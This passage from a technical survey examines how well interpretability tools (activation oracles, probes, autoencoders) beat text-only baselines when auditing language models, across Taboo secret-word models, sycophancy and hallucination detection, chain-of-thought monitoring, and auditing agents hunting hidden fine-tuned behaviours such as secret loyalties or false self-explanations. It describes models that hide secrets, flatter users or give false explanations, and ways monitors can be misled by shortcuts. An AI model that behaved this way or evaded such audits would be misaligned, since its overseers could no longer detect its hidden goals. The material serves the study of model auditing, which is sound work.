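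A low benchmark score can therefore result from a fault in the oracle's training, even when the activations contain the answer. The usual set-up also somewhat overstates how well an oracle would do in an outside audit. Karvonen and colleagues could train their oracle on the unmodified model, while an outside auditor may have only the suspect model.

### Guessing, missing activations and asking the target

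Even if the prompt contains no clue, a method can be right by luck. Shuffling breaks the link between names and attributes but doesn't make all attributes equally common. If 30 of 100 people like football, always answering "football" scores 30%. The score to beat is therefore at least the share of the most common answer, and it rises if the method has several attempts. With K equally common answers and k independent guesses, the chance that at least one guess is right is

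1 − (1 − 1/K)^k

With ten possible values, one random guess is right 10% of the time, and at least one of 32 independent random guesses is right 97% of the time. Patchscopes gets 32 attempts, but they are not independent and many don't name a possible value, so the extra attempts help it much less in practice.

Having a list of candidate answers also changes the task. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compares five ways to estimate how confident an oracle is in a secret word. The best method is to have the oracle score each possible word if the auditor can list them, and otherwise to sample twenty answers and measure how often they agree. Benchmark designers should state whether the auditor has such a list, since a random guess from 20 words is right 5% of the time, far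 more often than a guess without a list.

An oracle's answers are more reliable when its samples agree. On Taboo, Bauer and colleagues found that single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When they kept only the items where at least eight of ten samples agreed, 94.3% of the answers were right, but only 19.4% of the items remained. Agreement can't replace a check for guessing, though, because samples from an oracle with a strong bias toward "book" would also agree.

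Running the same oracle with no activations is a standard check for such habits. In PersonaQA, the question about "this person" doesn't include the name, so without activations the oracle could only guess from what people generally like. This check matters even more when the answer may already be in the oracle's own weights. The Qwen3 oracle revealed more about censored topics without activations than with them. It had the same knowledge as its target, so its correct answers were no evidence that it had read the activations.

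Activations from the unmodified model on the same prompt are a better control than no activations, because they resemble the oracle's usual inputs and encode the same text but not the new facts. Li and colleagues used this kind of control in their experiment with the ignorant target, and it exposed a problem that testing a text-only reader on the Fantasy dataset would have missed.

A behavioural baseline instead tests whether anyone needs the activations to find the secret. For PersonaQA they don't, because the target isn't hiding anything. Asking it directly gives more than 80% correct answers, compared with 14% for the oracle. The dataset can still show whether a method reads activations, but not whether the method is useful to an auditor. Taboo models refuse to say the secret word, but the cooperative ones give hints meant to help people guess it. A fair baseline would collect several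 hints and have another language model guess the word. The same comparison arises when auditing agents investigate fine-tuned models and can question the target indefinitely.

### Results that a model computes but never writes

In some tests, the oracle must report something the target works out during the forward pass but leaves out of its reply. Bauer and colleagues' test suite, AObench, has several. In one, the oracle predicts the numbers involved in an equation. In another, it predicts which option the target would choose on a multiple-choice question if it had to stop reasoning midway and answer immediately.

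Intermediate results never appear in the text, but an input-only baseline can often compute them. If the prompt is (17 + 25) × 3, the target may represent 42 internally, and a baseline that can add will also produce 42. For the multiple-choice task, an even simpler behavioural baseline is to interrupt the target and see what it answers.

The Secret Side Constraint task has the same weakness. Karvonen and colleagues describe the hidden instruction as being in the prompt in base64, a public encoding that a short program can reverse. A reader with the full prompt could decode it, although they state that the prompt alone is not enough to recover any of their secrets. The oracle's 59% therefore isn't evidence of access to information missing from the prompt.

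Items are more informative when the target makes a mistake. If it adds 17 and 25 and gets 41, a reader with only the prompt will answer 42, while a method that reads the activations should return 41. The reference answer must therefore be the target's answer, even when it is wrong. In experiments on school competition problems, Gemma 3 27B had to answer without writing any working. On the easier problems, descriptions from a natural-language autoencoder for the model included its answer 84% of the time when it was right, but only 47% when it was wrong. They never identified a wrong answer as the one the model would give. A reader who recovered the problem and solved it would also match the model's answer more often when the model was right.

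Asking about the target's mistakes doesn't fully solve the problem, because a good text reader can predict common ones. To ensure that the text reader fails, a designer could instead fine-tune the target on an invented arithmetic operation and ask for an intermediate value in a calculation that uses it. The text reader would see the numbers but wouldn't know the rule. The target would have to apply the rule reliably without writing out the steps; otherwise there would be no intermediate value to find.

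## Text classifiers against probes

A probe learns from labelled examples, so a fair text baseline should learn from the same examples. In the experiments on verbalizers, the text baselines were mostly language models given a prompt and a question, with no training on the benchmark. Such a model can miss a pattern that a simple classifier would learn from a few hundred labelled examples. The usual choice is a word-count classifier, which trains in seconds and uses no prior knowledge of the subject.

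### Word weights and logistic regression

TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency, turns a text into a list of numbers, one for each word in a fixed vocabulary. In its basic form, the weight of the word t in the text d is

w(t, d) = tf(t, d) · log(N / df(t))

Here tf(t, d) is how often t occurs in d, N is the number of texts, and df(t) is the number of texts that contain t. A word that occurs in every text gets a weight of zero, and a rare word gets a high one. Logistic regression then fits a coefficient β(t) for each word and a constant b, and estimates the probability of the positive label as

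P(Y = 1 | d) = σ(b + Σ β(t) · w(t, d))

where σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. A linear probe has the same form, with the entries of an activation in place of the word weights. In the imagined deception benchmark, where every deceptive item has "lie" in its system prompt, the classifier would give that word a large coefficient. A researcher who sorts the coefficients can see the cue directly.

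Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, fully specifies this baseline. The classifier counts single words and pairs of adjacent words, ignoring those that occur in only one question or in more than 95% of them. It uses the same five folds as the probe, with each fold serving once as the test set. If near-copies of a question appear in both the training and test sets, the classifier benefits as well as the probe.

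The classifier's main weakness is that it learns only from its labeled training examples. In the currency task, it could learn that "Canada" goes with "dollar", but this wouldn't help with a sentence about Australia if no training sentence mentioned that country. A language model would still answer correctly. The two kinds of text baseline therefore tend to fail on different benchmarks.

### How much of a probe's score the question explains

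When a small language model can't answer a question, it may refuse or invent an answer. Kazei tested whether the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything, predicts what it will do. The test set, ConfabQA, has 784 factual questions, some about obscure facts and some about events after the model's training cutoff. Besides TF-IDF, Kazei used three baselines that also don't use activations, based on features such as the question's length, the year it mentions, its subject area and its expected difficulty. The table gives accuracy in percent for Qwen3-1.7B.

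| What the predictor has to tell | Majority class | TF-IDF | Best of four baselines | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer will be correct | 70.0 | 76.7 | 80.0 | 82.4 |
| The same, pre-cutoff questions only | 52.7 | 79.7 | 81.8 | 84.8 |
| The same, obscure pre-cutoff facts only | 66.7 | 75.2 | 83.0 | 80.5 |
| Whether the model will refuse or answer wrongly | 73.2 | 82.0 | 82.0 | 89.4 |
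| The same, post-cutoff questions only | 62.6 | 77.4 | 77.4 | 87.0 |

On pre-cutoff questions, the probe for correct answers scores 32 points above the majority class, and TF-IDF scores 27 points above it. The probe leads the best baseline by only 3 points, which is within the variation between folds. A probe with no real advantage would still tend to show a small lead, because Kazei compares the best of 29 layers with the best of four baselines.

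The probe has a clearer lead in predicting refusals, but it seems to be detecting the word the model is about to write. The ten tokens most strongly associated with the probe's direction are all spellings of "as", and Qwen's refusals nearly always open with "As of my knowledge cutoff". An obvious behavioural baseline is to let the model write one token and use that to predict whether it will refuse. Kazei's data allow a rough estimate of this baseline's accuracy. In a sample of 30 refusals and 30 wrong answers to post-cutoff questions, all the refusals and three of the wrong answers began with a typical refusal opener. Sorting these replies by their first token would have been right in 57 of 60 cases, or 95%, compared with the probe's 87% on all such questions.

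The probe's lead also depends on the target model. In predicting refusals on ConfabQA, the probe led the best baseline by 16.3 points for Gemma 2 2B and by 2.2 for Llama 3.2 3B. On the public trivia sets PopQA and TriviaQA, the probe for correct answers led by 24.9 and 21.3 points for Llama but only by 4.4 and 9.6 for Qwen. The text may therefore be nearly sufficient for one target model but not for another, even on the same questions.

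### Control tasks test for memorization

Another concern about probes is that they may learn a task by themselves instead of reading something the target model has worked out. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Suppose the real task is to predict each word's part of speech from its activation. In the control task, every word in the vocabulary gets a random label and keeps it wherever it occurs, so "dog" might always have label 7 and "run" always label 3. The target model can't have encoded these labels, so a probe can predict them only by memorizing which label goes with which word. The measure is

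selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

If a probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 92% on the random labels, its selectivity is only 5 points. Much of its success on the real task may also come from memorizing words. Hewitt and Liang found that popular probes on the language model ELMo were not selective. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on the second but much less selective, so accuracy alone was a poor guide to which layer represented parts of speech better.

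A text baseline instead tests whether the text is enough to predict the label. A probe can pass either check and fail the other. In the imagined deception benchmark, a simple linear probe that has learned to detect the word "lie" may be quite selective, yet a keyword search does just as well. A large neural probe may be able to memorize random labels and still beat every text baseline, because the label depends on the target model's weights.

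Control tasks also need the randomly labeled items to appear in both the training and test data, because a probe can't learn a random label for an item it has never seen. Words recur this way, but whole prompts usually don't. For benchmarks whose items are whole conversations, a designer would have to assign the random labels to something that does recur, such as a name or a topic.

A simple probe is less likely to memorize but may miss information. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove that if two models with a standard final layer give identical output scores, their last-layer activations are the same up to an invertible linear map and a shift. They argue that such a change of coordinates should leave a family of probes unchanged. For probes of limited complexity, only polynomials up to some fixed degree meet this requirement, and linear probes are the simplest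 useful case. On a task about agreement between two tokens, a degree-2 probe scored 17 to 20 points higher in AUROC than a linear one. A text classifier that beats a linear probe may therefore lose to a slightly more complex probe.

### Hallucination datasets with the answer in the prompt

A hallucination is a fluent answer that is false or unsupported by its source. Researchers have published many methods for detecting hallucinations from activations. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, compared 22 detection methods on six datasets, using Llama-3.3-70B for all of them and eleven other models for a few. They report that four of the datasets put both the correct and the hallucinated answer in the prompt. In the other two, a model writes its answer freely and a judge labels it.

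Their text baseline has no training step. It is the cosine similarity of two TF-IDF vectors,

s = cos(tfidf(r_hal), tfidf(r_ref))

where r_hal is the hallucinated answer and r_ref the reference answer. The table gives AUROC for this score and for two supervised probes. SAPLMA is a method from 2023, which Hussain and Kantarcioglu implemented as a linear classifier on the last token's activation at one layer. DRIFT, introduced in the paper, uses the differences between activations at four upper layers.

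| Dataset | Answers | Text similarity | SAPLMA | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | In the prompt | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| MedHallu | In the prompt | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| TruthfulQA | In the prompt | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Legal | In the prompt | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| RAGTruth | Written freely | Not applicable | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| HaluBench | Written freely | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The baseline needs no activations, but it needs the reference answer, identified as such, which a detector in ordinary use doesn't have. It is not an input-only baseline in the usual sense, and its 0.98 on HaluEval doesn't measure how well a classifier could do from the prompt and the response alone. It is also unclear how the score produces a ranking, because the formula as printed gives both answers in a pair the same value. If the researchers instead compared each response with the reference, a correct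 response identical to the reference would always score highest, and AUROC would be close to 1 on every dataset with such pairs. A TF-IDF classifier trained on the prompts and responses, with the same split as the probes, would have been a clearer test, but Hussain and Kantarcioglu don't report one.

DRIFT's AUROC on HaluEval fell from 0.96 to 0.62 in a rerun with freely written answers. This is better evidence that most of the original score depended on how the dataset presented the answers.

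Hussain and Kantarcioglu flag a method's result as an artifact if its AUROC is within 0.05 of the text score on the same dataset. They argue that a flagged method's advantage can't be distinguished from zero because a single AUROC typically has an uncertainty of about ±0.024. But if two scores each have that uncertainty and their errors are independent, their difference has an uncertainty of about ±0.034, so a lead of 0.04 could be statistically significant. A small gap also doesn't establish that the method and the baseline use the same cue, and a better text classifier might close a large gap. The paper also applies the rule inconsistently, since it doesn't flag DRIFT's lead of 0.04 on TruthfulQA.

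On RAGTruth, where the model answers from retrieved documents, nearly all the methods score close to chance. The paper's text gives a range of 0.43 to 0.57, but its results table also lists 0.39 for one method and 0.78 for another. On HaluBench, the two supervised probes averaged 0.88 over twelve models. Hussain and Kantarcioglu call them the consistent exceptions, but a few other methods also did well there, including HaMI, which is also supervised and scored 0.87. Most methods that need no labels scored between 0.50 and 0.68.

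HaluBench may contain text cues. The similarity score reached 0.77 on it, although a diagram in the paper shows about 0.50 for both datasets with freely written answers. A DRIFT probe trained on HaluEval scored 0.73 on HaluBench, so the two datasets may share some regularities. The results for the two probes are promising, but a trained text classifier is still needed to show how much of the 0.91 comes from the text of the answers.

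### Labels that come from the text itself

Some labels describe the text, so a good enough reader can predict them from it. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) studied whether a model gives in when a user insists on a false claim or a strong opinion. They collected replies from two models and had GPT-5 label each conversation as sycophantic or not. They trained probes on activations from the end of the reply and, as a control, a TF-IDF classifier on the reply's text.

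| Target model | Subject of the disagreement | Probe AUROC | TF-IDF AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Fact | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Opinion | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fact | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Opinion | 0.92 | 0.84 |

The similar scores are not surprising, because the researchers had cut each reply down to the part that best showed whether the model gave in, where phrases such as "You're right to push back" are strong cues. Baez and colleagues conclude that the probes, particularly for Llama, must capture at least some structure that the text doesn't provide. But GPT-5 assigned the labels by reading the conversations, so the text contained whatever information GPT-5 used. The gap of 0.08 more likely reflects the limits of a classifier that only counts words.

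Their main conclusion comes from testing probes for one kind of sycophancy on the other. For Llama, the probe trained on facts scored only 0.61 on opinions, and the one trained on opinions scored 0.70 on facts, so they infer that Llama represents the two kinds differently. They report TF-IDF scores only within each kind, but a text baseline should repeat whatever comparison the conclusion depends on. If a TF-IDF classifier also did badly when transferred, the probes' drop in score might only reflect different phrasing in the two sets of replies.

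Probes can be worthwhile even when the text contains the answer, because they take little compute. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognize conversations that suggest a risk of significant harm, such as requests for medical advice. Their first synthetic examples relied too much on particular words, so they used a word-counting classifier to remove training items dominated by words such as "minor" or "trivial". On outside datasets, the probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models that read the text, with roughly a millionth of the compute. Larger prompted models had the best AUROC. With false alarms limited to 1% of harmless conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best language model reading the text caught 55%.

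McKenzie and colleagues define "high-stakes" by what the text indicates, so their argument doesn't require activations to contain information beyond the text. Because their claim is about saving compute, the most relevant baseline is a word-counting classifier, which also uses very little compute. Their results also suggest that probes and models that read the text make different mistakes. Sending the probe's uncertain cases to a language model and averaging the two scores improved on the probe alone, even when the language model performed worse than the probe.

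### Adding activations to a strong baseline

The conditional comparison described earlier for V-information also works with AUROC instead of bits. Li, Ma and Wang (2026) made this comparison on two cybersecurity tasks in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*. In the recall task, a model had to give the catalogue number of a known attack technique or software weakness, and an answer counted as an error if the number didn't exist. The other task was a multiple-choice test.

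Their baseline goes well beyond text. It combines five groups of features:

- the answer itself, such as the catalogue number or the chosen letter
- surface features such as length and format
- the words of the response or of the chosen option
- token probabilities and agreement between repeated samples
- the prompt

They fit a logistic regression to each group, then another one to the five resulting scores. The full predictor receives the same five scores plus a score from a probe on the activations. The gain from the activations is

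Δ = AUROC(baseline + activations) − AUROC(baseline)

| Task and target model | Baseline | Probe alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Recall, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 |
| The same, with the full response in the baseline | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

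The probe scores higher on the recall task, but it adds much less over the text classifier there. For Qwen, a classifier given only the catalogue number reached an AUROC of 0.983. The same numbers could appear in both training and test data, so a classifier could learn which ones were fake. A probe could do the same, and a control task that assigns a random label to each catalogue number would show how easily.

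The last two rows show how the gain depends on the baseline. Llama's answers usually include an explanation of its choice. Adding that explanation to the baseline cut the gain by about a third but hardly changed the score with both inputs. Ningzhi Li and colleagues also removed the token probabilities and repeated samples from both predictors. The gain from activations rose, but only because the baseline got worse, and the score with both inputs fell. If a paper reports only the gain, leaving information out of the baseline can therefore make activations look more valuable.

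All four main gains were statistically significant, which is good evidence that the probe adds something to these features. But the text part of the baseline only counts words, so it can't work out that an answer to a cybersecurity question is wrong, as a strong language model often could. The gain on multiple choice would probably shrink if the baseline included such a model's own answers. That gain also depends on the probe. Replacing Qwen's linear probe with a small neural network reduced it from 0.029 to 0.005, with a confidence interval that included zero.

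### Nine tasks about written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A simple way to monitor them is to have another model read it. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues, in *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks*, looked for tasks on which this fails, so that other researchers could use them to test better methods. They set four criteria for a good task:

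1. It has a reliable correct answer. Because a model's output varies from run to run, they mostly derive labels from many samples instead of one.
2. Existing general methods don't already solve it on new kinds of data.
3. It is possible in principle.
4. It has no shortcuts.

The paper compares linear, attention and sparse-autoencoder probes with TF-IDF on the chain of thought and with GPT-5.2 as a prompted reader, given a few examples or none. For most tasks, the score is the share of positives identified correctly times the share of negatives identified correctly. Random guessing scores 0.25, and always answering "yes" scores 0. The table shows results on data that differ from each method's training or tuning data.

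| What the method has to tell | Results |
|---|---|
| Whether Qwen3-32B will stop reasoning within 100 tokens | All probes above 0.90 AUROC; GPT-5.2 below chance |
| Whether Gemma 3 27B, told repeatedly that it is wrong, will use a command to delete itself | Linear and sparse-autoencoder probes best; AUROC similar for the probes and GPT-5.2 |
| Whether the reasoning will raise or lower the confidence Qwen later reports | All near chance |
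| Whether Qwen agrees with a user out of sycophancy | Probes and GPT-5.2 near chance; TF-IDF drops least |
| Whether Qwen followed a hint from a "Stanford professor" | Attention probe 0.67; GPT-5.2 without examples 0.46; TF-IDF 0.40 |
| Whether the answer is unusual for that prompt | Most barely above chance; TF-IDF 0.24 |
| Whether the reasoning is longer or shorter than usual for that prompt | GPT-5.2 and the attention probe best |
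| How uncertain the model is partway through | Typically worse than always predicting the average |
| Which sentences to keep in a shortened chain of thought | No method does particularly well |

Probes or TF-IDF beat GPT-5.2 on six of the nine tasks. Averaged over the seven main tasks, every probe, as well as TF-IDF, beat every version of the GPT-5.2 reader on the new kinds of data. Seven tasks are too few for a firm ranking, and some test sets are small. The one on when Qwen will stop has only 58 items.

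The controls for shortcuts are unusually thorough. Long chains of thought are more likely to be near their end, so the test set for stopping has equal numbers of positive and negative items within each 500-token length range. It is also balanced within each prompt, so recognizing a prompt doesn't help. The self-deletion items are matched by number of turns and length of the last reply. In the professor task, the hint is always correct. In an earlier version it could be wrong, and monitors reached an AUROC above 0.96 because checking whether the answer was right was often enough.

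Ivanova and colleagues point out that the sycophancy task still has a shortcut, because models that give in to a user tend to have been less certain to begin with. They interrupted the reasoning after each sentence, made the model answer immediately and measured how evenly it spread its probability over the options. This measure of uncertainty alone gave an AUROC of 0.83 on the new kind of data. A method could therefore do well by detecting uncertainty rather than sycophancy.

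They also warn against tasks that hide the start of the reasoning from a text monitor and ask about it later, because a probe could succeed by text inversion.

### A failed reader is not the strongest text baseline

The task of predicting when Qwen will stop shows that a single text baseline can mislead. GPT-5.2 did worse than chance on the new kind of data, and the probe's AUROC was above 0.90. TF-IDF, which had only the text, also did far better than GPT-5.2. Without the TF-IDF result, a researcher might have concluded that the answer was in the activations and not in the text.

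GPT-5.2 failed partly because it predicted that nearly every chain of thought would end soon. Half the test items were positive, but on the new kind of data the versions that gave a confidence score answered "yes" 93% of the time, and one version answered "yes" every time. Ivanova and colleagues tried several prompts without removing this bias, and they don't claim that the task is impossible for language models. Their trained methods also had the advantage of 46,160 labelled examples, while GPT-5.2 had a handful at most.

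That advantage makes the comparison unfair to language models as monitors, but a probe benchmark should still include TF-IDF. The probe has the same labels, so a text baseline should have them too. If the method under test is a verbalizer with no training on the task, a prompted language model is the closer match. But whether the benchmark requires activations at all depends on the best score that any text predictor can reach.

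TF-IDF isn't always the best text predictor either. On the professor task, its score fell from 0.65 on familiar data to 0.40 on everyday physical problems, probably because it had learned words specific to the original questions. The attention probe still scored 0.67 on the new problems. This is one of the more encouraging results for activations, although the new data came from only 20 questions.

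A language model fine-tuned on the probe's training labels could learn the dataset's regularities and also use general knowledge, which would combine the strengths of both text baselines. McKenzie and colleagues included such models, and a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B was among their best text-based methods by AUROC. Ivanova and colleagues did not, so their results don't show whether a model fine-tuned to classify the reasoning text could match the probes.

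## Agents that read only the transcript against agents with interpretability tools

An auditor seldom relies on an interpretability tool alone. Typically, a language-model agent reads a transcript of the target model's prompt and reply, consults a tool and then draws a conclusion. An uplift test measures the tool's contribution by having the same agent do the same task with and without it:

uplift = score(transcript and tool) − score(transcript)

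A tool has zero uplift if it accurately restates what the agent can already read, and negative uplift if its output misleads the agent. The definition doesn't specify whether the agent without the tool may also question the target model, and the uplift depends heavily on that choice.

### Predicting the effect of a prompt edit

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested three activation-reading tools on behaviours that nobody had trained into the target model. Its pipeline, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), looks for odd behaviour and edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a script with the function randomNum(max, min). The call randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 after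 an edit renamed the parameters to a and b.

The pipeline has four steps:

1. The target model answers each prompt 30 times. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. An investigator model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the replies and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question for deciding whether a reply shows the behaviour.
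3. The investigator tries roughly 10 to 15 edits to the prompt. After each edit, the target writes 30 new replies, and a separate model answers the fixed question for every one of them.
4. A judge model scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation, and the researchers discard investigations with low scores.

Each selected experiment becomes a claim that a particular edit changes the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. The claim counts as true if the measured change is at least 50 points and false if it is at most 15. The researchers leave out experiments that fall in between. With 30 replies per prompt, the standard error of the difference between two rates is at most √(2 × 0.25/30), or about 13 points, so a 50-point change is unlikely to be noise. The labels come from the measured changes, so they don't depend on whether the investigator's explanation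 is right. The false claims are fairly plausible, because each was a hypothesis that the investigator thought worth testing.

A predictor agent then reads the transcript and the claim and estimates the probability that the claim is true. If it has an interpretability tool, it can also make up to five calls. It can ask an activation oracle about a stretch of the transcript, or request natural-language autoencoder descriptions or sparse-autoencoder features for up to 32 tokens per call. The table gives three predictors' AUROC on 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B.

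| The predictor has | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| The transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Also an activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Also a natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Also a sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No predictor did better with a tool than with the transcript alone, and both kinds of autoencoder made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. Karvonen and colleagues tried hard to find a set-up in which the tools would help. They varied the number of calls from 2 to 10 and the number of tokens per call from 16 to 64, but every uplift for Opus fell between −0.012 and +0.004, and every confidence interval included zero. They also had another model optimize the prompts and settings overnight and, on short transcripts, gave the predictor the autoencoder's descriptions of every token at once.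 The result also held for Qwen3-8B, with and without written reasoning, and for all 4,433 Gemma claims before quality filtering.

The transcript-only predictor is a behavioural baseline, since it gets a reply from the target and the measured rate of the behaviour on the original prompt. That rate could be a cue. If a behaviour occurs in 40% of replies, no edit can lower it by 50 points, so the claim can be true only if the edit raises it to 90% or more. This may account for part of the baseline's 0.81, but it doesn't explain the lack of uplift from the tools, because the predictors with tools get the same rate.

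### Why the tool output did not help

The tools did change the predictor's answers. In one case, Gemma had wrongly explained a piece of decompiled code as a trick to prevent compiler optimizations. The autoencoder's descriptions repeated this idea at every token of the explanation and contained nothing about decompilers. The predictor correctly inferred that Gemma would make the same mistake without the surrounding code.

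In another case, Gemma called a tool for the Twitch channel "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt, and the transcript-only predictor identified this source. The predictor that used the autoencoder's descriptions, which were about famous streamers, wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference.

Each claim is that some feature of the prompt causes a behaviour. The tool outputs nearly always described both the feature and the behaviour, but the predictor could usually see both in the transcript. Karvonen and colleagues used a language model to search the autoencoder's descriptions for an explicit statement that one caused the other, and found one for 3 of 479 true claims (0.6%). When they searched the descriptions of every token, including those the predictor hadn't asked about, the figure was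 1.2%.

Weaker clues were common, but adding them to the transcript-only prediction raised its AUROC by only 0.001. At least one description supported the claim in 47% of true cases and 30% of false ones. The frequency of such clues alone predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.77 for the transcript-only predictor on the same claims.

The autoencoder also made the predictor more sceptical. Accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. If most claims had been false, the tool would have appeared to improve accuracy just because the predictor answered "no" more often. The balanced labels and AUROC guard against that.

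### How far the null result extends

This task doesn't require an interpretability tool, because anyone who can sample from the target could run the edited prompt and get the right answer. Karvonen and colleagues call it a proxy for questions without checkable answers, and acknowledge that most of the behaviours are simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a short story. More sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have a clearer representation in the activations. They still consider the result discouraging, because a tool for hard cases would ideally also help with easy ones.

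The tools could only read activations. The researchers excluded steering and other interventions because changing the target's state comes close to running the experiment that supplies the label. Some edits may have effects that nobody could predict without trying them, so we don't know how much improvement over 0.81 was possible.

Karvonen and colleagues also used the same data to test whether models have privileged information about themselves. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how edits affect their own behaviour, and trained each on the same data about the other model. Neither model had an advantage in predicting itself. Belinda Li and colleagues had found such an advantage with the same two models when the edit always removed a planted hint. The reason for the difference is unclear, but Karvonen and colleagues suggest that varied behaviours may need more training data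 before the advantage appears.

They also contrast the null result with earlier audits of fine-tuned models. With the secret-word models, for example, an auditor can look for concepts that seem out of place in the prompt. In the CHIVE cases, the cause is usually in the prompt, but the predictor lacks the link between the cause and the behaviour.

### Ten examples for every method

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from models whose decision rules are known exactly. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions from ten named fields, for example whether to violate a safety policy given the level of oversight and whether logging is on. Each model's rule is a randomly generated decision tree that uses one to four of the fields. The rule is only in the weights, so someone reading one prompt could not infer it.

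Every method gets the same ten inputs with the target's decisions. GPT-5.1 writes a rule based on these examples and the output of at most one tool, and GPT-4.1 applies the rule to 90 other inputs. The score is the share of the target's decisions on those 90 inputs that GPT-4.1 predicts correctly.

A third of the models also learned to explain their true rule, another third learned to give a false explanation based on irrelevant fields, and the rest learned no explanation. One of the baselines elicits the model's explanation by starting its reply with its decision and the word "because". The table shows average accuracy in percent.

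| Information besides the ten examples | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The target's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
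| None, but rules restricted to decision trees | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

A gradient measures how strongly a small change in a field would affect the model's preference for "yes" over "no". Relevance patching, a related method, gives each field a relevance score. Only these two methods consistently beat the baseline of the ten examples alone. Sparse-autoencoder features and the logit lens, which converts an activation into likely next words, stayed within a point of that baseline. This matches the CHIVE result for tools that read activations.

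The most demanding baseline, in the last row, is a program that takes a majority vote among decision trees consistent with the ten examples. It uses no information from inside the model. Plain gradients beat it only when the models give no explanation, by 0.8 points. Relevance patching beats it by 2.6 and 3.1 points in the first two columns but by only 0.2 in the third. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because an auditor wouldn't normally know that the rule is a tree. But it suggests that much of the accuracy gain could have come from better use of the examples.

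The evidence that gradients help is stronger when agents are asked which fields the rule uses. Zhong and colleagues score this with F1, which penalizes both missing and superfluous fields. For models without explanations, the score was 61.6 from the examples alone, 68.0 for the tree program, 73.6 with gradients and 78.4 with relevance patching. They also analyzed the scores each tool gives to individual fields. Whether a field was part of the rule explained 56% of the variance in these scores for relevance patching, but at most 2.3% for the sparse autoencoder and the logit lens. For the logit lens, 47% of the variance depended only on which field was being scored, so its output would look much the same whatever rule the model had learned.

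Zhong and colleagues also derive a limit on what any tool can add. Let D be the ten examples, V the target's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the target's decision on it. For the best possible predictors,

accuracy(D, V, W, X) − accuracy(D, V, X) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

with the information measured in nats. If the tool output adds 0.005 nats (about 0.007 bits), accuracy can improve by at most 5 points. As with V-information, a limited agent can gain more than this.

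### Why budgets should match

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) show how much an auditor's prompts can matter. They trained 56 versions of Llama-3.3-70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. An investigator agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses. With ordinary chat, it found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. It did no better when it could also have the target model continue raw text, but in two thirds of those runs it didn't use the option. Success rose to 58.0% when an auxiliary model wrote a varied set of texts for the target model to continue and returned all the results.

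Both versions of that tool gave the investigator the same access to the target, so the gain came from more and better prompts. An interpretability tool can get a similar advantage if it runs on well-chosen prompts that the baseline agent never sees. In *AuditBench*, the tools that read activations used 50 generic prompts, so comparing their results with the 58.0% partly measures the difference in prompts. *Pando* avoids this problem by giving every method the same fixed inputs.

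Even with the same inputs, the agents' budgets can differ in other ways. A gradient estimates the effect of changing each of the ten fields, while an auditor without access to the model's internals would have to change them one at a time and query the model again. With ten such additional queries, the examples-only baseline might identify the fields that matter as well as the gradients do. Zhong and colleagues don't let the agent choose its own queries, which they name as a limitation. A benchmark designer should therefore match the number of queries and also report what the baseline can do with more, since extra queries are easy to run in many real audits.

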